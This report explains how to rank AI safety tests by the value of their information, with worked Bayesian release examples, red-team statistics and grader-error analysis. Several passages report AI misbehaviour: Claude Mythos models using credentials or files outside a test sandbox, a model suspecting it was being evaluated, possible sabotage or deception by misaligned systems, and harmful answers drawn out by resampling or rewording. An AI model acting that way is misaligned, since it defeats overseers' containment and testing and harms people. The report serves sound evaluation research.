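# Planning AI safety tests by the value of the information they give

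## The decision that an evaluation campaign serves

Developers of advanced AI systems test them before release to learn whether they could cause serious harm. Each test uses money and expert time and can delay the release, so someone has to choose which ones to run. Value-of-information design, a method from decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty), ranks tests by how much their possible results would improve a decision. A test has no value for the decision if none of its possible results would change it, even if the test is good science.

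An evaluation campaign is a planned series of tests of one AI system, run to inform one decision. The planner therefore starts from the decision and works back to the tests. The decision usually depends on whether the system exceeds a safety threshold, which is the level of dangerous capability, or the rate of harmful behaviour, above which the developer may not release the system without further measures.

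### Two thresholds in current use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines a High level and a Critical level for each. In general terms, a High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model opens a new kind of route to severe harm "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

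A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can use tools to find zero-days (software flaws that defenders do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working exploits for them, with no human involved. Or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model to meet this definition. The definition may change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still gave the April 2025 wording when OpenAI placed the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra at the Critical cyber level in October.

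Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is called CB-2. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, applies it to systems that can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use the model to design and deploy a weapon from end to end, where it would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold concerns weapons that could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A separate, lower threshold covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic (2026) revised the CB-2 wording in May to match more closely the danger it had in mind. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, the company ran automated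 evaluations and evaluations with human participants, and concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR examined this finding in an outside review of the public evidence.

Both thresholds are described in prose, and evaluators cannot directly observe whether a model meets one. They observe scores on substitute tasks instead. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have crossed the actual threshold. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle the matter. Testing can also leave doubt. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. An evaluator in that position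 has a degree of belief, which is natural to express as a probability.

### Capability and behaviour

The Critical cyber level and CB-2 are capability thresholds, which concern what a determined person can get a system to do. A behaviour threshold concerns how often a system does harm in the course of its work, and requires different evidence.

A single success is strong evidence that a system has a capability, provided the test task resembles the real one. Repeated failure is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Their effort is usually called elicitation, and it covers the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training they use to try to bring out a system's full capability. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world.

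A single harmful act shows only that a model's rate of harmful behaviour is above zero, and the evaluator has to estimate how far above. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic placed the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to contain it. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios had no solution except escape, so 3.1% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. A failure rate depends on the tasks, and it may also depend on the test setting, since Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did.

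Some thresholds draw on evidence about both what a system can do and how it tends to behave. Anthropic has one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems that might pursue aims their developers did not intend. A system reaches this threshold when it has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. The argument for its safety may then rest partly on its behaviour, including evidence that it has no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

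### The parts of the problem

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was a Critical model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported preliminary evidence that Astra was. By 1 September, after further evaluations, it believed that Astra met the definition. The unknown state in OpenAI's decision was Astra's true level of capability, which mattered to the decision but could not be observed directly.

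A decision problem also needs a list of possible actions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research before making a recommendation. Asking for more evidence is therefore one of the actions, and it has its own downsides. OpenAI described two later actions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra while it worked to meet its safety standards.

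Each action brings some loss in each possible state. Safety frameworks focus on the loss from releasing a dangerous system, but holding back a harmless one also brings a loss. When OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability in November, it pointed to the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). If delay brought no loss, the safest policy would be never to release anything, and there would be no reason to test.

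The last part is the set of tests and what each one costs. The tests in OpenAI's framework range from automated evaluations, which staff can repeat for every new model, to "deep dives" such as laboratory studies in biology and attacks on the model by human experts.

### The release example

A small numerical example combines these parts. Its numbers are illustrative, and the results are this report's own calculations.

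An evaluator must decide whether to release a system that is either safe or unsafe. The system's failure rate is the share of tasks in which it does the harmful thing at issue. This rate is 0 if the system is safe and 1 in 100 if it is unsafe. Before any test, the evaluator assigns a probability of 0.2 to the system being unsafe. Losses are measured in units of the loss from holding back a safe system.

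| Action | System is safe (probability 0.8) | System is unsafe (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 100 |
| Hold back | 1 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, releasing it has an expected loss of 100 × p and holding it back has an expected loss of 1 − p. These are equal when p is 1/101, or just under 1%, so the evaluator should release the system only if p is below that figure. At the starting probability of 0.2, the expected loss is 20 for release and 0.8 for holding back, so without further evidence she should hold the system back. A test could change that decision only if it could bring p below 1/101.

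### Changing a probability in the light of a result

The probability before a test is the prior, and the probability after taking the result into account is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it takes its simplest form in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. The rule is then:

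posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the result is if the system is unsafe, divided by how probable it is if the system is safe. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the system is unsafe, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that it is safe. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the system is unsafe, even if the result looks striking.

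Suppose a reviewer searches the system's training records for a warning sign that occurs in 60% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If she finds it, the likelihood ratio is 6, the odds that the system is unsafe rise from 1 to 4 up to 6 to 4, and the posterior probability that it is unsafe is 0.6. If she does not, the ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.9, and the posterior falls to 0.1. The search is quite informative, but on its own it is useless for the release decision, because 0.6 and 0.1 are both far above 1 in 101 and the evaluator would hold the system back in either case. To justify release, the evaluator needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/25 or less, which would lower the odds from 1 to 4 to at most 1 to 100.

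The same rule applies to direct trials. A single failure proves the system is unsafe, since a safe system never fails. An unsafe system gets through a single task without failing with probability 0.99, and a safe one with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.99, so one task without a failure lowers the probability that the system is unsafe from 0.2 to about 0.198.

The release example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation from trial to trial, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about which system one has. The chance that the system fails its next task is 0.2 × 0.01, or 1 in 500. A system known to fail at random in 1 task out of 500 has the same forecast. If that known system fails, the forecast for the following task is still 1 in 500, because the failure was chance and gave no new information about the system. If the system in the release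 example fails, the evaluator learns that it is unsafe, and her forecast rises to 1 in 100. Testing can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, so a planner has to distinguish the two even when they produce the same forecast.

The example is simple so that readers can check every step by hand and see what each added complication changes. Real failure rates, however, can take more than two values. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks is neither safe nor unsafe as the example defines those terms, but it would fail about 100 times in a million tasks. The example also omits intermediate options, such as releasing the system to a few vetted users. It assumes that the evaluator notices every failure, that trials are independent, that the system behaves the same way in testing as in use, and that it does not change throughout. The prior of 0.2 is a judgement that another evaluator could reasonably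 dispute.

### Tolerated risk in published frameworks

The 1-in-101 threshold is the tolerated risk, and it depends only on the two losses. If the loss from releasing an unsafe system were 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 1 in 10,001. The method requires either a tolerated risk or the losses from which to calculate one.

Published frameworks supply very little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria from established risk management and found none that expressed tolerated risk as a combination of severity and probability. A few companies put numbers on severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's figure for misuse is more than one hundred deaths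 or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company attaches a probability to its figure, so readers can't tell how large a chance of such harm it would accept. None of the twelve companies set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

That study predates Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026, but the newer documents also describe risk mainly in words. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic said its new Risk Reports would quantify risk, but the main claims about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are that expected harm is "low" or that some form of it is "very unlikely". Anews reports that OpenAI's November proposal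 calls for common benchmarks based partly on perplexity, which measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Such benchmarks would help place a model on a scale of capability, but they would not set the probability of disaster at which to stop.

This reticence is understandable, because nobody has good data on how often AI systems cause catastrophes, and a precise figure could suggest knowledge that its authors lack. But Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find that tolerance hard to examine. Similarly, an evaluator who releases a system while believing there is a 5% chance that it is unsafe has treated a wrong release as at most 19 times as bad as a needless delay, whether or not she writes that figure down.

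## How to compute what a test is worth before it is run

An evaluator who has written down her losses and her prior can calculate what a test is worth before she runs it. Her probabilities imply how likely each result is and, together with her losses, what she should do after seeing it. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed the method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for business decisions, such as whether to accept a batch of parts after inspecting a few. Ronald Howard took up the same subject in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*.

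### The calculation

The evaluator starts with the action she would take without any test, and its expected loss. Then she lists the results the test could give. For each result, she works out its probability, her posterior after seeing it, the action that would then have the lowest expected loss, and the size of that loss. She averages these losses, weighting each by the probability of its result. The value of the test is the expected loss without the test minus this average.

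Let L(a, s) be the loss from action a when the system is in state s, and let z be the test result. E is the average over whatever is still unknown, "min" means choosing the action with the lowest figure, and the vertical bar means "given".

value of a test = min E[L(a, s)] − E[ min E[L(a, s) | z] ]

value of perfect information = min E[L(a, s)] − E[ min L(a, s) ]

net value of a test = value of the test − cost of the test

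Someone with perfect information learns the true state before choosing, so she can pick the best action for each state. No test can reveal more than the true state, so the value of perfect information is an upper limit for every test. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote their formulas in terms of utility and showed that using losses leads to the same choices. The third formula also requires measuring the cost of testing and the loss from a bad decision on the same scale, so that they can be added. For example, if a campaign would delay the release of a safe system by a month, the cost of testing should include that delay.

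*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value of a test is never negative, because the evaluator can always ignore the result and do what she would have done anyway. A theorem in the Cambridge lecture slides *Sequential Decisions* states that if the test is free and some result might change her decision, she does strictly better by waiting for it. Both statements assume she uses the result correctly.

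### The release rule and the release example

Comparing the expected losses of the two actions, as before, gives a rule for any pair of losses, which is to release the system only if

odds that the system is unsafe ≤ (loss from a needless delay) ÷ (loss from a wrong release)

In the release example the limit is 1 to 100, which is the tolerated risk of 1 in 101 expressed as odds.

Without tests, the evaluator holds the system back, at an expected loss of 0.8. If she knew whether the system was safe, she would release it only if it was, and would lose nothing. The value of perfect information is therefore also 0.8.

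Now suppose she considers a plan of 400 trials. (These figures, and the others for the release example below, are own calculations from its illustrative numbers.) An unsafe system gets through 400 trials without a failure with probability 0.99 to the power of 400, or about 0.018. The test has two results that matter:

- At least one failure, with probability 0.196. The system is certainly unsafe, so she holds it back and loses nothing.
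- A clean run, with probability 0.804. The odds that the system is unsafe fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 223, so she releases it. The remaining chance that it is unsafe is 0.45%, which gives an expected loss of 0.447.

The average loss with the test is 0.804 × 0.447, or 0.36. Without the test it was 0.8, so the plan is worth 0.44.

The table shows the same calculation for other plans, minus the cost of testing, which is assumed to be 0.0005 per trial. At this rate, the cost of 2,000 trials equals the loss from holding back a safe system.

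| Trials planned | Probability unsafe after a clean run | Action after a clean run | Value | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4% | Hold back | 0 | −0.05 |
| 300 | 1.21% | Hold back | 0 | −0.15 |
| 321 | 0.98% | Release | 0.006 | −0.15 |
| 400 | 0.45% | Release | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 597 | 0.06% | Release | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | Release | 0.80 | 0.30 |

A plan of 300 trials is worth nothing because the evaluator would hold the system back even after a clean run, which would reduce the probability that the system is unsafe from 20% to about 1.2%. If a clean run reassured her enough to release the system anyway, her expected loss would be 0.98, and she would have done better not to test. Raiffa and Schlaifer found a similar effect in factory inspection, where a larger sample can make decisions worse if the inspector applies an arbitrary rule for accepting the batch.

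The break-even point is 321 trials, the shortest plan in which a clean run justifies release. The value then rises quickly to 0.75 at 600 trials, close to the maximum of 0.8, and further trials add very little. An extra trial is worth running as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than 0.0005, which stops being true after 597 trials. The evaluator doesn't have to run exactly 597, since any plan of 500 to 700 trials has more than 90% of the best net value. The calculation assumes that she runs every planned trial, although in practice she could stop at the first failure.

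A planner can rule out many plans without the full calculation. The value of perfect information is 0.8, which is the cost of 1,600 trials, so no longer plan can be worthwhile. Raiffa and Schlaifer tighten this limit by showing that extending a plan is never worthwhile if the extension costs more than the expected loss the plan leaves. After 600 trials the remaining expected loss is 0.048, which is the cost of 96 more trials, so the best plan can't be longer than 696 trials.

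In an MIT lecture, the engineer de Neufville suggests a stricter screen that rejects any test costing more than half the value of perfect information. He says he cannot document this rule and bases it on the observation that real tests are far from perfect. The rule would be too strict for the release example, where a long clean run comes close to proof, because it would exclude a plan of 1,000 trials that has a net value of 0.30.

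### Why the first few hundred trials can be worth nothing

In the release example, the first 320 trials have no value for the decision, and then returns rise sharply before they diminish, although people often expect the first observations to be the most valuable. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under fairly general conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information can be zero. *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, a paper by Chade and Schlee, explains that when it is, any useful information must have increasing returns over some range.

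A small amount of information changes the probabilities only slightly. If one action is clearly better than the others beforehand, it is still the best one afterwards. If the decision maker can adjust her action by degrees, she will adjust it slightly, but a slight adjustment near the best action barely changes the expected loss.

The result has exceptions, some of which Radner and Stiglitz gave themselves. They also assumed a finite number of states and possible signals. Chade and Schlee (2002), in *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, say this assumption rules out most analyses of how much information to acquire, and they give more general conditions for the same effect. The result also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that the returns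 never increase under one natural measure but almost always increase somewhere under another. An evaluator who pays for each trial should measure the amount of information by the number of trials.

The release example is an exception if the evaluator starts out less worried. With a prior of 0.005, below the tolerated risk of 1 in 101, she would release the system without testing, at an expected loss of 0.5. A failure in the first trial would reverse that decision and avoid a loss of 100. The chance of this is only 1 in 20,000, but the first trial is still worth 0.005, ten times what it costs, and each later trial is worth slightly less than the one before. De Lara and Gilotte (2007), in *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, describe a property of the information that guarantees a zero starting value for every decision maker, whatever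 her preferences. Trials that can produce a rare but decisive failure lack this property, so their starting value depends on what the evaluator would do by default. If she would otherwise release, even a short test benefits her because it might find a failure, but if she would otherwise hold back, she needs a plan long enough for a clean run to change her mind.

Raiffa and Schlaifer work through a case in which no sample is worth taking. A factory receives 500 radio potentiometers and expects about 2.5% of them to be defective. Given the costs, it should inspect the whole batch only if it expects more than 9.3% to be defective. Perfect information would be worth 2.72 times the cost of inspecting one part, so a sample of more than two parts would cost more than it could be worth. Even if both parts in a sample of two were defective, the expected share would rise only to 7.1%. The factory would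 still accept the batch, so it should do so without taking a sample.

The price of a trial can have the same all-or-nothing effect. In the release example, the best plan shrinks gradually as trials become more expensive, from 597 trials at a price of 0.0005 to about 500 at 0.0013. Above roughly 0.00134, no plan is worth its cost, and the evaluator should hold the system back without testing it. A short plan is not the best one at any price. An evaluator who divides a fixed budget evenly among many systems may therefore end up with several tests that are all too short to affect any decision.

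Common ways of choosing a sample size don't guard against this. The blog Healthcare Economist, summarising a textbook chapter on health economics, describes two. Researchers work out how many patients their grant will pay for, or they choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. In the release example, 161 trials give an 80% chance of seeing at least one failure if the system is unsafe. But the evaluator would hold the system back whether or not she saw one, so the trials would be worth nothing.

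Two tests that have no value separately can also be valuable together. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease that doctors treat only when they are sufficiently sure of the diagnosis. The doctor's observations and an AI system's analysis may each fall short of that level alone but can reach it together. Similarly, in the release example, neither a search of training records for a warning sign nor a plan of 300 trials is worth anything on its own. But if the search finds no sign and the 300 trials are clean, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to about 1 to 184, which is low enough to justify release. Together the two tests are worth 0.33, provided their results are independent given whether the system is safe. A planner who discards every test with no value of its own would miss this combination.

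### The dispute over priors and losses

Critics usually object that nobody can state the numbers this method needs. There is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the prior, and a ratio of 100 to 1 between two very different losses looks arbitrary.

Raiffa and Schlaifer anticipate the complaint and answer that every decision of this kind depends on some weighing of probabilities and consequences, and that leaving the weighing to intuition makes the decision more arbitrary. They remark that statisticians treat the conventional figures of .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe" while paying little attention to the consequences of a mistake. This is a good argument for writing the numbers down, but it does less to show that the numbers are reliable. Raiffa and Schlaifer also say that the judgements behind most applied decisions rest on substantial objective evidence. That may be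 true of decisions about spare parts, but it is much harder to claim for the risk of an AI catastrophe.

A more practical reply is to vary the numbers and see what changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. Ades and colleagues (2004) note that medical researchers use value-of-information calculations for this as well as for deciding whether more research is needed. The calculation shows whether a disagreement about an input would change the decision, and how much would be lost by getting it wrong.

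The next table does this for the prior. The 597-trial plan is the best one for a prior of 0.2, and the last column gives its net value to someone with a different prior.

| Prior probability unsafe | Break-even trials | Best plan | Net value of best plan | Net value of 597 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 71 | 368 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 321 | 597 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 459 | 688 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

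The break-even point ranges from 71 trials to 459, so a clean run of 100 trials would satisfy only the most optimistic of the three evaluators. But they have less reason to argue about the plan than about the prior, because all three would gain from running 597 trials, and for each of them that plan is at most 0.07 worse than her own best plan. The disagreement matters more when priors are extreme. With a prior above about 0.6, no plan is worth running and the evaluator should hold the system back at once. With a prior below 1 in 101, she would release it by default.

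With the prior back at 0.2, raising the loss from a wrong release from 100 to 1,000 moves the break-even point from 321 trials to 550, and raising the loss to 10,000 moves it to 779. Each tenfold increase adds only about 229 trials, because every clean trial multiplies the odds by the same factor. An evaluator who is unsure whether a catastrophe is a thousand or ten thousand times as bad as a delay can therefore plan for the larger figure with a moderate number of extra trials. At a loss of 1,000,000, however, even the best plan is not worth running.

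In this example, the method is much more sensitive to the assumed failure rate than to the prior or the losses, though those attract most of the criticism. If unsafe systems fail in 1 task out of 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the break-even point rises about tenfold, to 3,218 trials, and testing at 0.0005 a trial is no longer worthwhile.

Another difficulty is that some harms have no market price. Raiffa and Schlaifer reply that the scale doesn't have to be money. The director of a clinic who is considering a new drug could count patients cured, and allow for side effects by asking how much higher the cure rate would have to be before he would adopt the drug. An evaluator could similarly ask how many needless delays she would accept to prevent one wrong release. Raiffa and Schlaifer also reuse J. Sittig's example of toughened glass for buses, in which the danger to drivers and passengers from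 one defective sheet counts as ten times the cost of making a sheet. With that figure, the best plan is to test 8 sheets from a batch of 200, even though testing destroys them. Because the factor of ten is written down, a bus company or a regulator could dispute it.

Howard also put a price on small risks of death. In a 1980 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, he imagines offering someone money to take a pill that has a small chance of killing them painlessly. If a person would accept $1,000 for a risk of 1 in 10,000, they value small risks at a rate of $10 million per life. Howard thinks this rate suits only small risks, and that a person may still regard their life as infinitely valuable in a moral sense.

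Howard also argues in his paper that only the person at risk, or someone that person has chosen, may ethically use this method, and that nobody may impose a large risk on others without their consent. This is a serious objection to using such figures to decide whether to release AI systems, because a developer that releases a dangerous system imposes the risk mostly on people who never agreed to it. For imposed risks, Howard proposes a limit based on society's experience, with insurance to cover the damage. On his view, a developer may do the arithmetic, but it shouldn't decide alone how large a loss to assign to a wrong release.

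### Use in decisions about AI

Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, applies the method to companies deciding which AI projects to try out. He uses the value of perfect information as an upper limit on what a pilot could be worth, then calculates the value of the specific pilot from the number of cases it would cover and how much results vary from case to case. He recommends against a pilot that costs more than its information is worth, unless someone can name an independent reason for running it.

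One of his examples is an AI agent that issues refunds without human approval. The framework allows it to run only in "shadow mode", in which people can observe its errors but it doesn't create any savings. The pilot therefore has an information value of zero for estimating how much money the agent would save. A company could still fund it to learn the error rate, which matters for the separate decision of whether a riskier pilot is acceptable.

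Srivastava also sets a limit on losses. In another example, 1% of refund requests are unsafe, each one that gets through costs $200, and the company accepts a loss of up to $300,000 a year. A pilot at 300 cases a day has an expected annual loss of $219,000 without any controls, which is within the limit. At the proposed 1,644 cases a day, the expected loss would be about $1.2 million, and the controls would have to stop 75% of the unsafe requests to meet the limit. A successful pilot at the lower volume wouldn't show that the controls can stop that many.

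All of these cases are synthetic. Srivastava's software passes 279 tests, which shows that it follows the rules he wrote, but he says its thresholds still need validation in the field. Refunds are also an easy case, because a company can count its losses in dollars and observe them within a year.

To plan a test campaign this way, a frontier developer would first have to state how much risk it tolerates, a figure that Stelling and colleagues found missing from published frameworks. Without that figure or the losses it is based on, an outside reader cannot work out how long a run of tests without failures would have to be to justify a release, or whether the tests a developer reports could have changed its decision.

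## How much a run without failures proves

In the release example, 321 trials without a failure justify release only because the example assumes ideal test conditions. Few real tests meet all of these conditions. When a test doesn't, the evaluator usually needs more trials, and sometimes no number is enough.

### The arithmetic of a clean run

A system that fails each task with probability p gets through one task without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. In the release example a safe system always produces a clean run, so (1 − p)^n is also the likelihood ratio of that result. The evaluator needs a ratio of 1/25 or less, which means

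n ≥ ln 25 ÷ −ln(1 − p), or about 3.2 ÷ p

where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives the earlier figures of 321 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 3,218 for 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 10,000 she needs 32,188. (The figures for the release example are again own calculations.) At 0.0005 a trial, the longest of these runs would cost 16, or twenty times the value of perfect information.

An evaluator who would rather not state a prior can instead calculate an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. If a system fails each trial with probability p, its chance of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 321 trials without a failure, the upper limit is 0.93% with 95% confidence, so a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The probability that the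 rate is below 0.93% also depends on the prior, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

To get such a probability when the rate could take any value, statisticians often use a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) describes a belief about a rate whose average is a/(a + b), and after n clean trials it becomes Beta(a, b + n). An evaluator who starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and sees 321 clean trials will have Beta(1, 322). She then gives a 3.9% probability that the rate is above 1 in 100 and expects the next task to fail with probability 1/323. In the release example, the same clean run gives a forecast of about 1 in 10,000, some thirty times lower, because the prior there gives an 80% probability that the rate is exactly zero, while Beta(1, 1) gives that possibility no weight.

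### What a red-team result can support

Red teams attack a model to see whether they can get it to do harm. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much an unsuccessful attack should reassure a developer. Kaur argues that safety benchmarks are informative about harms above a certain rate, which an evaluator can work out before running the test, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless.

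In the model, an unsafe system does harm at rate p and an acceptable one at rate r × p, with r set to 0.5 in the main calculations. The likelihood ratio of a clean run of n trials is then [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n. Kaur derives the required ratio from the prior odds and the two losses, as in the release rule above. With even prior odds, and a wrong release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the required ratio is 1/100. The last column of the table gives Kaur's minimum numbers of trials. The middle column (own calculation) gives the numbers for the same odds and losses if an acceptable system never fails.

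| Failure rate of an unsafe system | Trials needed if an acceptable system never fails | Trials needed if it fails half as often as an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 92,097 |

The factor of two comes entirely from r. If an acceptable system also fails sometimes, a clean run is unlikely for both acceptable and unacceptable systems, so each clean trial gives only about half as much evidence to tell them apart. In general, the number of trials needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − r).

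The assumption is realistic, but it makes running 915 trials and allowing no failures a poor plan. A system that fails once in 200 tasks gets through 915 of them without a failure only about 1% of the time, so the evaluator would hold back nearly every acceptable system. She should allow some failures instead. Each failure roughly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, and she needs about 139 extra trials to offset it. She would need about 2,700 trials, with up to 13 failures allowed, for an acceptable system to pass even half the time (own calculation). A planner therefore also has to consider how likely a reassuring result is.

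Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the most anyone could feasibly run. If a harm is rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, completing that many trials without a failure cannot halve the odds that the system is unsafe. For such harms, the paper recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

Kaur also compares a clean run with a single observed failure. On a benchmark of 520 prompts, the two are equally strong evidence if an unsafe system would fail on about 1 prompt in 750. At higher failure rates, the clean run is stronger evidence. At a rate of 1 in 100, an unsafe system would fail about five times in 520 trials, so a single failure suggests that the system is acceptable.

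Kaur then examined eight public evaluation suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough that a system that fails once in 100 tasks would have less than a 5% chance of a run without failures. None is large enough to give the same result for a system that fails once in 1,000. Such a system would pass all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, 59% of the time. Kaur assumed these failure rates rather than measuring them, so the comparison is about the suites' size, not their quality.

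The same formula covers skilled attackers who adapt as they go. It requires the shares of unsafe and acceptable systems from which a campaign of attacks gets a harmful result. In Kaur's illustration these are 90% and 10%, so an unsuccessful campaign has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. Two independent unsuccessful campaigns have a ratio of 1/81, which would be enough for the release example. But a high attack success rate doesn't guarantee an informative test, because a campaign may also succeed against most acceptable systems. If it succeeds against 85% of them instead of 10%, the ratio is only 2/3, and the evaluator needs eight unsuccessful campaigns.

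To estimate the first figure, a developer has to run the campaign against a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the previous answers.

### Mistakes by the grader

A grader has to decide whether each trial was a failure, and in large test campaigns the grader is often another language model. If it catches 80% of failures, an unsafe system's recorded failure rate drops from 1 in 100 to 0.8 in 100, and the evaluator needs 401 trials with no recorded failures instead of 321.

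That is a modest requirement, but the calculation assumes that the grader misses failures at random. Suppose instead that there is an 80% chance it catches all of this system's failures and a 20% chance it catches none. On average it still catches 80%. But an unsafe system now has at least a 20% chance of a clean record however long the test lasts, so the likelihood ratio never falls below 1/5 and no number of trials justifies release. The evaluator would do better to spend some of her budget on testing the grader, for example by planting known failures among the trials.

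False alarms also reduce the value of a test. If the grader wrongly flags 1 trial in 1,000, a safe system gets through 321 trials without a flag only 73% of the time, and through the 597 trials of the best plan only 55% of the time. If the evaluator treated every flag as a real failure, the net value of the best plan would fall from 0.45 to 0.11. A reliable human check of each flag would recover the difference, which equals the cost of nearly 700 trials. A safe system produces less than one false flag per campaign on average, so the check should be well worth its cost.

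### Many prompts or many repetitions

A grader with a blind spot keeps making the same mistake, so extra trials add little. Extra test tasks also add little if they are similar. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will probably handle the others too. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the release example would need about 610 prompts instead of 321. Kaur warns that this correction is approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

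A run without failures can prove much less if it repeats one prompt than if it uses different prompts. Suppose an unsafe system always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. It has a 0.04 probability of passing a test of 321 different prompts, but a 0.99 probability of passing 321 repetitions of one randomly chosen prompt. If it instead fails 1% of the time on every prompt, both tests are equally likely to catch it. For a fixed number of trials, different prompts are therefore always at least as good as repetitions for catching a system with a high average failure rate. Repetitions may still take less work, since nobody has to write new prompts.

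Repeating a request can also reveal failures that don't appear in a single answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

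But even 10,000 repetitions of one request are weak evidence of how a model will answer a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the tested model, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

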